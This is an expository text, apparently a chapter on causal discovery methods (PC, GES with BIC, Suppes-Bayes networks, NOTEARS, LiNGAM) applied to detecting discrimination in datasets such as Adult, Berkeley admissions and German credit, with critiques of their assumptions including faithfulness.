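In a series of studies, Zhang, Wu and Wu at the University of Arkansas learned a graph with PC and then measured effects along its paths. They used the original PC algorithm in the Tetrad software, with a threshold of 0.01.

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* puts sex, age, race and native country in the first tier of the Adult data, education and marital status in the second, and all other variables in the third. It measures direct discrimination by the natural direct effect, with women as the starting group, and indirect discrimination by the effect along the paths through redlining variables. The paper computes both measures in both directions and reports discrimination if any result exceeds 0.05, a threshold it attributes to the British sex discrimination law of 1975.

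With marital status as the redlining variable, they found a direct effect of 0.025 and an indirect effect of 0.175, and concluded that Adult contains indirect but not direct discrimination against women. They found the reverse in 60,421 records from the 2001 Dutch census, where the outcome is a high-income occupation. The direct effect was 0.220 and the indirect effect was 0.001.

(The 2016 preprint gives Adult 65,123 records, while the version published in 2017 gives 48,842. The difference, 16,281, is exactly the size of the dataset's standard test portion, so the authors may have counted that portion twice. The two effects are the same in both versions.)

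The indirect effect in Adult is hard to believe as a causal effect of sex. For marital status to account for 17.5 points of the income gap, men in the data must be far more likely to be married than women. But every legal marriage in the United States in 1994 was between a man and a woman, so marriage rates could not have differed that much between the sexes in the whole population. The difference must come largely from which people the dataset includes. PC assumes there is no such selection and cannot detect it.

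The data-release study uses a stricter criterion. Opposite gaps can cancel out in an average, so Zhang and colleagues require the gap to be below 5 points in every subgroup. They prove that it is enough to check the subgroups defined by the outcome's direct causes other than the protected attribute, because the gap in any other valid grouping is a weighted average of the gaps in these subgroups.

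In Adult, PC made all nine other attributes direct causes of income. With two values each, they define 512 subgroups, 376 of which contain people. The gap between men and women ranged from −0.85 to 0.67, with a mean of only 0.004. Men were ahead by more than 5 points in 90 subgroups, and women in 49. The paper concluded that Adult contains direct discrimination. Another paper by the same authors had reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, using the same algorithm and α but slightly different tiers (marital status was in the third tier this time).

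Neither conclusion is very secure. The mean of 0.004 is too small to matter, but one would expect gaps as large as 0.85 in subgroups with only a few people. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a relaxed criterion, which requires a high probability that the gap is small. But they estimate that probability with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives only a lower bound. For Adult, they report that at least 26% of gaps are below 15 points, although by a simple count 63% of the subgroups have gaps of 5 points or less.

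The Dutch result is much stronger evidence of a consistent difference. Besides sex, the direct causes of occupation were education and age, which define 12 subgroups. Men were ahead in all 12, by 6 to 44 points. But as with income in Adult, the arrow may stand for unrecorded mediators, such as field of study or years out of work.

### Repairing the data, and later work

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the discrimination they found. They change the probabilities of the outcome given its direct causes as little as they can to bring both effects to 0.05 or below, then generate a new dataset from the modified graph. In the Adult dataset, this lowered the direct effect to 0.013 and the indirect effect to 0.049. Classifiers trained on the new data also met the limit. Depending on the type of classifier, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or by less than half a point.

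The repair worked less well on the Dutch data. Zhang, Wu and Wu report in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* that four types of classifier trained on the repaired data still had direct effects between 0.059 and 0.103, all well below the original 0.220 but above the limit.

This later paper also deals with indirect effects that data cannot determine even when the graph is known. Suppose that education is the redlining variable, and that marital status influences income both through education and in other ways. Calculating the effect through education requires marital status to have its male value on one path and its female value on another for the same person, and no record contains both. The paper therefore derives upper and lower bounds. In Adult, the indirect effect through education lies between −0.114 and 0.361, which is too wide to support a conclusion. With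 type of employer as the redlining variable, it lies between −0.014 and 0.016, which is narrow enough to be useful.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, extended the approach to rankings. They used the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants, and kept 8 of the 20 attributes because the sample was small. Age was the protected attribute and housing the redlining variable. They first converted each person's rank into a continuous score, using a model in which the difference between two people's scores determines the odds that one ranks above the other. They then used PC to find a graph of the attributes and the score. The paper doesn't report the threshold for PC's tests, and the only tiers it gives are the assumptions that age has no causes and the score has no effects.

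The study is unusual because the authors constructed two of the three rankings, so they knew part of the right answer. The effects are fractions of the average score in the favoured age group, and the limit is again 0.05.

| Ranking | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all attributes, including age | 0.231 | 0.055 |
| Sum of all attributes except age | 0.026 | 0.061 |
| By amount of credit | 0.005 | 0.013 |

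The verdicts for the first two rankings match how the rankings were built, but the estimated effects are less reassuring. The second ranking ignores age, so the correct graph has no arrow from age to the score, and the direct effect should be exactly zero, not 0.026. The indirect effects of 0.055 and 0.061 are only just over the limit of 0.05, too close for a method with errors of about 0.026 to classify reliably.

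All these studies compute effects as if the graph were fully directed and correct, but PC often leaves edges undirected, especially between variables in the same tier. The later work of Zuo and colleagues, described in the previous section, does not require a fully directed graph.

### Types of variable and binning

The right independence test depends on the type of data. Wu and colleagues list the chi-squared test for discrete variables, partial correlation for continuous ones, and a likelihood ratio test based on conditional Gaussian distributions for mixed data. Social data are usually mixed, and the standard tests fit them poorly. Partial correlation detects only linear relationships, so it can miss one in which income rises with age and then falls. The likelihood ratio test assumes that a continuous variable is Gaussian within each combination of the discrete variables' values, which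 is not true of most incomes.

Many researchers avoid the problem by sorting every variable into a few bins. Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute in Adult to two values, partly to save time and partly because finer categories leave too few people in each group. But holding the bin fixed still lets the variable vary within it. Suppose sex influences income only through working hours, and the data record hours only as above or below 40. Men who work more than 40 hours may still work longer than women who do, so sex and income remain associated within each bin. With enough data, PC will wrongly keep a direct edge between sex and income.

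In the Berkeley data, reducing department to two values reverses the sign of gender's direct effect on admission. Departments A to F run from the highest overall admission rate to the lowest, so a natural way to bin them is to group A, B and C together and D, E and F together. In the first group, 57.6% of men and 42.4% of women got in. In the second, the rates were 21.7% and 22.5%. The chi-squared statistic for gender and admission given the binned department is 47 on 2 degrees of freedom, so PC keeps the edge at either threshold. The direct effect of being a woman is +7.1 points in the full table and −9.4 in the binned one. By Zhang and colleagues' limit of 5 points, the full table shows direct discrimination against men, and the binned table shows it against women.

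The cause is department C. It was much harder to get into than A or B, and it received 82% of the women's applications in its group but only 19% of the men's. Binning the departments therefore recreates the paradox within the group, after splitting by department had removed it.

### The order of the columns

PC's output can also depend on the order of the variables in the file. Colombo and Maathuis explain how with an abstract example, which is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose that race and region are unrelated, that both influence income, and that income and region determine a loan decision. Race and the decision are then independent given income and region, so PC should remove the edge between race and the decision.

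Suppose one test wrongly indicates that income and the decision are independent given region and savings. If PC runs this test first, it removes the edge between income and the decision. Income is then no longer a neighbour of the decision, and region is not a neighbour of race, so neither race nor the decision has both income and region as neighbours. PC therefore never tests race and the decision given both, and the false edge between race and the decision stays. If PC tests race and the decision first, it correctly removes that edge. The order of the columns then determines whether the graph shows a direct effect of race on lending.

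Colombo and Maathuis found that PC's output depended heavily on the order of the variables in data on 5,361 yeast genes, measured in only 63 organisms. They ran PC with 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run gave about 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared under every ordering and about 2,000 appeared under at most half of the orderings.

Their solution, PC-stable, fixes each variable's list of neighbours before testing sets of a given size, and updates the lists only when it moves on to larger sets. The remaining edges are therefore the same for any ordering. PC-stable needs more tests and takes longer than PC, according to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016). It also does not correct the original mistake. In the lending example, it always removes both the false edge from race to the decision and the true edge from income.

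The arrows can still depend on the order, because a pair may have several separating sets and PC records only the first it finds. If one test is wrong, some of those sets may include the middle variable of a triple while others do not. A conservative variant checks all the sets and leaves the triple undirected if they disagree. Colombo and Maathuis found that this directs very few edges in practice, and proposed a majority vote instead. When two triples require opposite directions for the same edge, Colombo and Maathuis's fully order-independent version marks the edge with two arrowheads. These record a conflict between tests and have no causal meaning.

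Order dependence is a minor problem when there are few variables and many records, so it probably matters less in Adult and the Dutch census than binning or the choice of threshold. Checking for it by running PC on the two-valued Adult data under 25 variable orderings would take about 22 minutes, at 52 seconds a run.

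## Discovery by scoring graphs

The PC algorithm judges edges one at a time, so a wrong test result early on can cause errors in every later step. Score-based methods instead score each candidate graph on how well it describes the data, and search for the graph with the highest score. They don't require a significance threshold, but the score has a threshold built in, which on the Berkeley data is far stricter than any that researchers normally use in tests.

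### Fit against complexity

A graph's likelihood is the probability of the observed data when the graph's parameters take their best-fitting values. Adding an arrow can never lower the likelihood, since the larger model can always imitate the smaller one. Judged by likelihood alone, a graph with every pair of variables joined would always do at least as well as any other. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore subtracts a penalty:

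BIC = ln L − (k/2) × ln n

Here L is the likelihood, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of records. An arrow improves the score if it raises 2 ln L by more than ln n for each parameter it adds.

BIC is reliable in large samples because its penalty for each parameter is ln n, where n is the number of records. An unnecessary arrow raises 2 ln L by about one per parameter on average, whatever the sample size, so the penalty eventually exceeds the gain. A necessary arrow raises 2 ln L in proportion to n, which grows much faster than ln n, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty.

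With categorical data, the number of parameters grows quickly as a variable gains direct causes. A yes-or-no outcome needs one probability for each combination of its direct causes' values. Admission at Berkeley needs six probabilities if it depends only on department and twelve if it also depends on gender.

### Greedy Equivalence Search

Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs, far too many to score. There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. According to Chickering's *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (2002), finding the best graph is NP-hard under a related Bayesian score, and most researchers expected the same of other common scores. (No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.) Practical algorithms therefore examine only a small part of the space. The best known is Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which works as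 follows:

1. Start with a graph that has no edges.
2. In the forward phase, consider every equivalence class that one can reach by adding a single edge to some graph in the current class. Move to the class with the highest score, and repeat until no addition raises the score.
3. In the backward phase, do the same with deletions, until no deletion raises the score.
4. Return the CPDAG of the final class.

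GES moves between equivalence classes because equivalent graphs have the same BIC but different neighbours. For example, adding y → z to the graph x → z makes z a collider, but no single added edge can make z a collider in the equivalent graph z → x. A search through individual graphs would choose between these two arbitrarily, and the choice would affect which graphs it could reach next. GES is also fairly fast, because BIC is a sum with one term per variable, and adding an edge changes only the terms of variables whose direct causes change.

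The forward phase of GES can add false edges. Suppose sex influences income only through eight weak mediators. The association between sex and income combines all eight contributions, so it may be the strongest in the data, in which case GES would first join sex directly to income. Once GES has joined the mediators to both, the direct edge no longer improves the fit, and the backward phase can delete it.

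Greedy searches often get stuck at a solution that no single step improves. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that greedy equivalence search (GES) avoids this with enough data, provided that some acyclic graph of the measured variables captures exactly the independences in the distribution. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes that BIC meets the theorem's conditions for categorical data and for linear Gaussian data, and presents a variant that outperforms GES. In smaller samples, GES can stop at the wrong equivalence class. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) describes a common improvement that adds a third phase to try reversing edges.

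### The Berkeley admissions under BIC

With 4,526 applicants, each parameter costs ln(4,526), or 8.42. GES on three variables takes only a few steps:

| Step | Edge considered | Rise in 2 ln L | Parameters added | Penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gender–department | 1,220.6 | 5 | 42.1 | +1,178.5 |
| 1 | Department–admission | 855.3 | 5 | 42.1 | +813.2 |
| 1 | Gender–admission | 93.5 | 1 | 8.4 | +85.0 |
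| 2 | Department–admission, department not a collider | 855.3 | 5 | 42.1 | +813.2 |
| 2 | Department–admission, department a collider | 783.6 | 10 | 84.2 | +699.4 |
| 3 | Gender–admission | 21.7 | 6 | 50.5 | −28.8 |

GES first joins gender to department, then department to admission, with department not a collider. Joining gender to admission at the second step instead would raise the score by at most 85. Once the first two edges are in place, adding a direct edge between gender and admission would lower the score, so the forward phase ends. Deleting either existing edge would also lower the score, so both stay. The result is gender — department — admission, with no direct effect of gender on admission. PC returns the same graph at a threshold of 0.001.

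The rise of 21.7 is the likelihood-ratio version of the chi-squared statistic of 19.94 from the previous section. Its p-value is 0.0014, so a test at the 0.01 level keeps the edge. BIC would keep the edge only if the p-value for the six parameters together were below about 4 in a billion.

One can also read BIC as a rough measure of how probable each graph is in light of the data. On that reading, the graph without the direct edge is about 1.8 million times more probable than the graph with it. This sounds like overwhelming evidence that the committees ignored gender, but it is nothing of the kind. BIC compares no gender difference anywhere with a separate, unrestricted difference in each of six departments, and neither describes Berkeley well. Five departments show no clear difference, and department A shows a large one. More specific hypotheses get different results:

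| Assumed influence of gender on admission | Rise in 2 ln L | Penalty | Does BIC include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate effect in each department | 21.7 | 50.5 | No |
| The same change in the odds in every department | 1.5 | 8.4 | No |
| An effect in department A only | 19.1 | 8.4 | Yes |

By the same reading, the third hypothesis is about 200 times more probable than no effect. This comparison favors it unfairly, because it was chosen after looking at the data. But even after dividing by six for the choice of department, it is still over 30 times more probable. GES never scores this hypothesis, because an arrow into admission adds parameters for every department at once.

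BIC can also miss a consistent bias against women. Suppose that departments A to E had each admitted women at a rate 12 points below men, with the total number of places unchanged, and that department F had admitted both at the same rate. The direct effect would be about −10 points, twice the limit that Zhang, Wu and Wu use. But adding the arrow would raise 2 ln L by only about 43, so BIC would still leave it out. A model with one effect for all departments would easily detect this bias.

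In a larger sample with the same proportions, BIC would include the Berkeley edge once there were about 11,700 applicants. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (2015) points out that what counts as a "large" sample depends on the number of parameters, which here depends on how finely the records describe the mediator. With all 101 departments and 12,763 applicants, the penalty for a direct edge would be about 955. With the six departments binned into two groups, as in the previous section, the direct effect is −9.4 points and the penalty would be only 16.8, so BIC would easily include the edge. The graph therefore shows direct discrimination against women when departments are recorded crudely, but not when they are recorded in detail.

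The problem is worse with more attributes. In the PC graph of the two-valued Adult data, income's direct causes other than sex define 512 subgroups, so for an arrow from sex to income, BIC would subtract about 5,500 from twice the log-likelihood. This helps to explain why GES produces a much sparser graph of Adult than PC does in *Causal Humility* (2026).

Users can also change the penalty. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* describes a version of BIC that multiplies the penalty by an adjustable constant, and any multiplier below 0.43 would keep the Berkeley edge. For linear Gaussian data, every positive multiplier preserves the property that the large-sample guarantee depends on, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the choice is as much a matter of judgement as the choice of PC's threshold.

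A missing arrow in a BIC graph is therefore weak evidence that a decision-maker did not discriminate directly. It is safer to include the arrow, estimate the direct effect with its margin of error, and compare the estimate with a limit chosen in advance. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* compares the effect with a limit, but it calculates the effect on a discovered graph, so the direct effect is always zero if that graph has no arrow.

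### A network built to find discrimination

Bonchi and colleagues released the first discovery method designed specifically to study discrimination, the Suppes-Bayes causal network, in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2017. It combines BIC with the philosopher Patrick Suppes's theory of causation, in which an event is a "prima facie" cause of another if it happens earlier and makes the other more likely.

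Each node of the network stands for one value of an attribute, so "female" and "male" are separate nodes, as are "loan granted" and "loan denied". The method has four steps:

1. Using tiers supplied by the analyst, allow arcs from each node to nodes in the same or later tiers.
2. Remove every arc u → v unless v is more common among people with u than among people without it. This condition is called probability raising.
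3. Search for the subset of the remaining arcs with the highest BIC, starting from an empty graph and adding or removing one arc at a time.
4. Give each remaining arc the weight P(v | u) − P(v | not u).

Random walks on the network then give each group a discrimination score. A walk starts at a group, such as "female", and follows arcs at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, until it reaches the favourable or the unfavourable outcome. If it reaches a dead end, it starts again. The group's score is the share of walks that reach the unfavourable outcome first, so 1 means the most discrimination and 0 the most favouritism. The share of those walks that pass through a legitimate node, such as a low level of education, measures how much of the discrimination is explainable. For individuals, who belong to several groups at once, Bonchi and colleagues use a version of PageRank,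 Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

The method was tested on three large tables and the Berkeley admissions data. Building the network took seconds for Adult and German credit, and a few minutes for census-income, which covers 299,285 people.

| Dataset | Nodes | Arcs | Some of the highest scores | Some of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92 | 230 | Unmarried 1; young 0.995; Black 0.994; female 0.98 | Husband 0; male 0; from India 0.002; old 0.018 |
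| German credit | 73 | 102 | Over 52.6 years old 0.86; single man 0.791 | Unskilled resident 0; 30.2 or younger 0.186; divorced, separated or married woman 0.294 |
| Census-income | 386 | 1,426 | Not in the labour force 0.59 | Doctorate 0; Asian or Pacific Islander 0 |

The near-binary scores in Adult are a poor measure of how much discrimination there is. In Adult, 87.9% of Black people and 74.8% of everyone else earned $50,000 or less, and this 13-point gap becomes a score of 0.994. The score for men is 0, although about 70% of them also earned $50,000 or less. Bonchi and colleagues regard the near-binary scores as a strength, because they separate discrimination clearly from its absence.

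To see why, consider an extreme case in which a lender approves 51% of one group and 49% of another, with 15,000 applicants in each and no other attributes. BIC keeps an arc from the first group to approval and one from the second to denial, each with a weight of 0.02. Every walk from a group follows its only arc, so the second group's score is 1, the same as if the lender had denied everyone in that group.

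Some of the other results depend on faulty data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of German credit, reports that the widely used original has "severe errors" in its coding. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so one cannot recover a person's sex. The scores for "single man" and "divorced, separated or married woman" therefore do not describe the groups they name. Also, the outcome is whether customers kept to their credit contracts, not a decision by the bank.

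The highest score in census-income, 0.71, belongs to a code for people to whom a question about moving house did not apply. The second highest, 0.625, belongs to values above 94.5 for weeks worked in a year, but that column probably holds the survey year, 94 or 95. The fifth highest belongs to a range of the weights that statisticians use to make the survey representative.

Bonchi and colleagues also present a case in which their method finds no discrimination and older methods do. In German credit, the rate of bad outcomes is 24 percentage points higher for foreign workers than for others, but "foreign worker" has no arcs in their network. They note that the comparison group is tiny, since 963 of the 1,000 customers were foreign workers. The BIC penalty may matter as much. On the counts they print, an arc from "foreign worker" to the outcome would raise 2 ln L by 11.6. The penalty for adding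 it would be 6.9 if the outcome had no other direct causes and 13.8 if it had one other. The arc may therefore be missing because there was too little data for the number of parameters.

### Testing its premises

On the Berkeley data, the network has arcs from "male" to departments A and B, from "female" to C, D, E and F, from A and B to "admitted", and from the other four departments to "rejected". There is no arc from gender to the decision. Every walk from "female" reaches "rejected" through a department, so the explainable share is 1. Bonchi and colleagues conclude that women's choice of departments accounts for the whole gap. (The 40 admitted men missing from department B in their copy of the table change the weight from "male" to B from 0.194 to 0.183, but not the conclusion.)

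They prove that their method finds the correct network with unlimited data, if the tiers are correct and complete and any errors in the records are uniformly random. The theorem also requires conjunctive parents, meaning that a node with several causes occurs only after all of them have. This can make sense for cancer, in which mutations accumulate, and members of the same group also use these networks to study tumours. At Berkeley, it would mean that every rejected applicant had applied to departments C, D, E and F. Each applicant in these records applied to only one department, so the theorem does not cover the example used to showcase the method.

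When parents are not conjunctive, Bonchi and colleagues claim only that the network includes the true arcs that satisfy probability raising. In simulations with 15 nodes and 100 records, *Modeling cumulative biological phenomena with Suppes-Bayes Causal Networks* (2016) found that Suppes's conditions alone removed some false arcs but did not identify the correct set. The method relies on BIC to select among the remaining arcs.

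The probability-raising condition still allows most protective effects, in which a cause makes an outcome less likely, because the opposite outcome has its own node. If a degree makes denial less likely, it makes approval more likely, so the network can include an arc from "degree" to "approved". The condition fails when a direct effect and the overall association have opposite signs. Women at Berkeley had a lower admission rate overall, so the method discards any arc from "female" to "admitted" before BIC is applied, even though the direct effect in department A favours women. With enough applicants, BIC could include this effect only as an arc from "female" to "rejected", which a reader would take as discrimination against women.

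Treating values as separate nodes also prevents the network from representing that an applicant to A did not apply to B, because probability raising forbids arcs between values that exclude each other. Among men, the fitted network treats the two choices as independent, so it gives each man a 6% chance of having applied to both. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* objects that the method is impractical with many attribute values. The census network took only a few minutes, so computing time seems less of a concern than how to interpret 1,426 arcs between individual values.

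The 2017 version by Bonchi and colleagues adds a procedure for learning the order of the variables from the data. On Adult, it gave the same five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring groups as the analyst's tiers did, with scores such as 0.941 for women and 0.034 for men. Bonchi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not need an analyst to supply the order. But probability raising is symmetric, so if u makes v more likely, then v makes u more likely. BIC gives equivalent graphs the same score, so it often cannot determine the direction either. The agreement may mean only that the scores depend more on associations than on the direction of the arcs. The explainable shares changed more. The share of men's advantage that passed through managerial jobs rose from 0.587 to 0.773, which could matter a good deal to an employer trying to justify a pay gap.

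### Continuous optimisation

GES changes one edge at a time. NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts all the arrows at once. It represents a graph as a matrix W, in which each entry is the strength of one variable's linear effect on another. It then minimises the squared error in predicting each variable from its direct causes, plus a penalty on the total strength of the arrows, subject to the constraint

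trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

where W∘W squares every entry and d is the number of variables. The left side adds up contributions from directed cycles of every length, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles. Because the expression is smooth, standard numerical methods can follow its slope. DAGMA (2022) replaces it with a function based on a determinant, which is faster to optimise.

The main objection is that squared error depends on the units of measurement. With two variables and no penalty, the error is smaller when the arrow points to the variable with the larger variance. Suppose working hours have a standard deviation of 12 and incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000. With income in dollars, the method draws hours → income. With income in units of $10,000, its standard deviation is 3 and the arrow reverses. In 2021, Reisach and colleagues showed that variances in the usual simulated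 tests tend to increase from causes to effects. NOTEARS could therefore do well in those tests by pointing arrows toward variables with larger variances, and it did much worse once the researchers rescaled the variables.

A variable coded 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, far less than the variance of age in years. Squared error therefore favours an arrow from sex to income, which is the right direction, but also one from a loan decision to the applicant's age, which is impossible. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this bias but doesn't help identify the correct direction. Tiers can rule out impossible arrows like the one from loan decision to age, but not arrows between variables in the same tier.

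### Directions from the shape of the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can determine causal directions that independence tests and BIC leave undetermined. It assumes that each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent, non-Gaussian noise.

Suppose that x and e are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and that y = x + e. Regressing y on x leaves the residual e, which is independent of x. Regressing x on y leaves the residual (x − e)/2. When y is 2, both x and e must be 1, so this residual is exactly 0. When y is 0, it can be anything from −1 to 1. Its spread depends on y, which shows that x → y is the right direction. If x and e were Gaussian, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both regressions, and the method could not determine the direction.

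Binkytė and colleagues describe DirectLiNGAM, which extends this comparison to many variables. It uses each variable to predict the others and puts the one most nearly independent of the remainders first in the causal order. It then subtracts that variable's influence from the rest and repeats the process. Finally, it regresses each variable on those before it in the order and sets small coefficients to zero, which produces a single, fully directed graph.

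Categorical variables break the central assumption. In the earlier loan example, 62% of married and 36% of unmarried people got a loan. The remainder after predicting the loan from marriage is 0.38 or −0.62 for a married person and 0.64 or −0.36 for an unmarried one, so it depends on marriage. Predicting marriage from the loan fails similarly, with remainders of about 0.37 or −0.63 for people with a loan and 0.63 or −0.37 for those without. Neither direction fits the model, but the algorithm still picks one. Race, sex, marital status and most decisions are categorical, so this problem affects the most important arrows in fairness data.

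LiNGAM may still be useful for finding which variables are adjacent. In a study of heart-failure data, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) found that one version of LiNGAM recovered 10 of the 27 edges in a benchmark graph and added 3 false ones, the lowest total error of the four algorithms compared. But the comparison ignored the direction of the edges, and finding the direction is the main reason for using LiNGAM.

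## The faithfulness assumption

When two variables test as independent, the PC algorithm rules out a direct effect of either on the other. This inference relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from d-separation in the true graph. A finding of no direct discrimination usually relies on faithfulness too, because it means that the graph has no arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome.

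### How it differs from the Markov condition

Under the causal Markov condition, the structure of the graph implies certain independences in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data is implied by the structure of the graph. The Markov condition alone can never rule out an arrow, because a graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independences and therefore fits any data.

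Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, show which conclusions of the SGS algorithm need which assumptions. SGS is a slower relative of PC that tests whether each pair of variables is independent given every possible set of the others. If every test result is correct and there are no unmeasured common causes, the edges SGS keeps are correct under the Markov condition alone. Its removals are correct only under adjacency-faithfulness, the assumption that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent given any set of the other variables.

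Directing the edges requires orientation-faithfulness, the assumption that in any unshielded triple, every set that separates the two outer variables excludes the middle variable if it is a collider and includes it if it is not.

Many researchers who never use discovery algorithms make a similar assumption. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of dropping a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

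### The argument that cancellation has probability zero

Faithfulness fails if, for example, two effects of the same variable cancel exactly. The usual defence is that this would be an extraordinary coincidence. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the mathematics for linear Gaussian systems, and the argument has four premises:

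1. A finite list of numbers, the strengths of the arrows, describes the system.
2. Each extra independence requires some polynomial in those strengths to equal zero. If an attribute affects a mediator with strength a, the mediator affects the outcome with strength b, and the attribute affects the outcome directly with strength c, then attribute and outcome are uncorrelated only if c + ab = 0.
3. The solutions of such an equation form a surface with no volume, and there are finitely many such surfaces.
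4. The strengths behave like random draws from a distribution with a density, which gives zero probability to any region without volume.

It follows that unfaithful systems have probability zero. The first three premises are fairly safe, but the fourth concerns how the strengths arise. It is reasonable if a, b and c arose independently, but false if somebody chose c to offset ab. The conclusion also covers only exact cancellation, and a test on a finite sample cannot distinguish a very small correlation from zero.

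### Two cancellations

Suppose that a city offers interview training, mainly to applicants from a minority group. The figures are invented:

| Group | Trained | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Yes | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Minority | No | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Majority | Yes | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| Majority | No | 350 | 105 (30%) |

Among people with the same training, minority applicants are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job, so the direct effect is −0.2. But 80% of minority applicants took the training, compared with 30% of majority applicants, and training raises the chance of getting a job by 40 percentage points. The indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2, which cancels the direct effect, and both groups are hired at the same rate, 42%.

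PC first tests each pair of variables for independence with nothing held fixed. Group and hiring are exactly independent, so PC removes their edge and records the empty set as their separating set. It keeps the other two edges because those pairs are dependent in every test. Training is then the middle of an unshielded triple and is not in the separating set, so PC makes it a collider: group → training ← hiring. In this graph, hiring causes training, even though the training came first. The graph correctly implies that the total effect of group on hiring is zero, but wrongly implies that the direct and indirect effects are also zero.

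A larger sample would not help, because the wrong graph implies exactly the independence in the data. It also fits as well as the true graph with one parameter fewer, so it gets a better BIC score. Chickering's theorem about GES requires only that some acyclic graph captures the independences exactly. The wrong graph does, so GES is certain to return it with enough data.

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that cancelling paths can also hide an effect in experiments that intervene on the cause. If one could assign people to groups and let their training change as a result, the hiring rate would not change. To detect the discrimination, an experiment would have to hold training fixed, for instance by sending employers identical applications under different names.

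Effects can also cancel across subgroups. Suppose Plečko and Bareinboim's startup hires 50% of young men and older women but 30% of young women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, the hiring rate is 40% for men, women, younger applicants and older applicants. Any two of gender, age and hiring are then independent, so PC removes every edge, even though gender affects the hiring rate in both age groups. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) describes a related cancellation across the levels of an unmeasured variable and recommends relying less on exact independence tests.

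### Balance by design

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover objected to the probability-zero argument because policymakers sometimes try to make two effects cancel. This objection is serious in fairness research, where equal outcomes between groups are a common policy goal.

The clearest cases are adjusted scores. In the 1980s, US public employment offices reported some applicants' aptitude-test results as percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group, a practice that Congress banned in 1991. If the percentiles are accurate for these applicants, their distribution is the same in every group. Race and the reported score are independent, even though the office used race to calculate the score, so PC would remove the edge between race and score. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise approval rates produces the same pattern.

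Quotas produce an exact cancellation only in some circumstances. If women are half of the applicants and the employer reserves half of the jobs for them, women and men are hired at equal rates. If women are 30% of the applicants, the same quota gives them a much higher hiring rate than men, and the dependence of hiring on sex is easy to detect. Affirmative action that gives some weight to group membership usually narrows a gap without closing it, so it is more likely to produce a near-cancellation than an exact one.

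Institutions can also keep a gap closed by continually correcting it. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that systems with mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium are very likely to violate faithfulness. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, analyses the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He argues that such violations differ from those caused by cancelling paths, are probably widespread, and are not covered by the traditional defences of the assumption. Weinberger is less worried about the consequences, because models at different time scales can still represent the system properly. An employer that checks its hiring rates every month and corrects any gap might show no gap in annual data, while monthly data would show both the gaps and the corrections.

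In other work, Weinberger defends faithfulness case by case, using general modelling assumptions rather than claims that it rarely fails. A fairness study taking this approach would need to find out whether anyone was trying to equalise outcomes across groups. If so, the independence of group and outcome is poor evidence that the decisions ignored group membership.

### Weak effects and near-cancellation

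Effects do not need to cancel exactly for PC to miss them. For Gaussian data, the usual test of a partial correlation r (the correlation that remains after holding k other variables fixed) uses the statistic

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − k − 3)

where n is the number of records. At a threshold of 0.01, the test finds a dependence if z is above 2.58 or below −2.58. To do so 80% of the time, the expected value of z must be about 2.58 + 0.84 = 3.42. For a partial correlation of 0.05, this requires about 4,700 records. With 1,000 records, the expected z is only 1.58, and the test finds the correlation about one time in six.

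A correlation of 0.05 is large enough to matter. With two groups of equal size and an overall approval rate near 50%, it corresponds to a gap of 5 percentage points, the threshold at which Zhang, Wu and Wu report discrimination. On the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 customers, PC would remove the edge about five times in six. If the smaller group were only 10% of the sample, the same gap would give a correlation of about 0.03, and the test would need about 13,000 records to reach 80% power.

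PC also removes an edge as soon as one test finds independence, so it keeps a weak edge only if every test detects dependence. If ten tests each had 80% power and were independent of one another, PC would keep a true edge only 11% of the time. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the actual probability is usually higher, but it cannot exceed the power of the test with the lowest power.

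In the heart-failure study, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, PC missed 20 of the 27 edges in the benchmark graph, some of them perhaps because the effects were weak. The study had 299 patients, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 with 80% power at the 0.01 threshold. The benchmark may also explain some of the missing edges, because it relied on a single expert and contained cycles.

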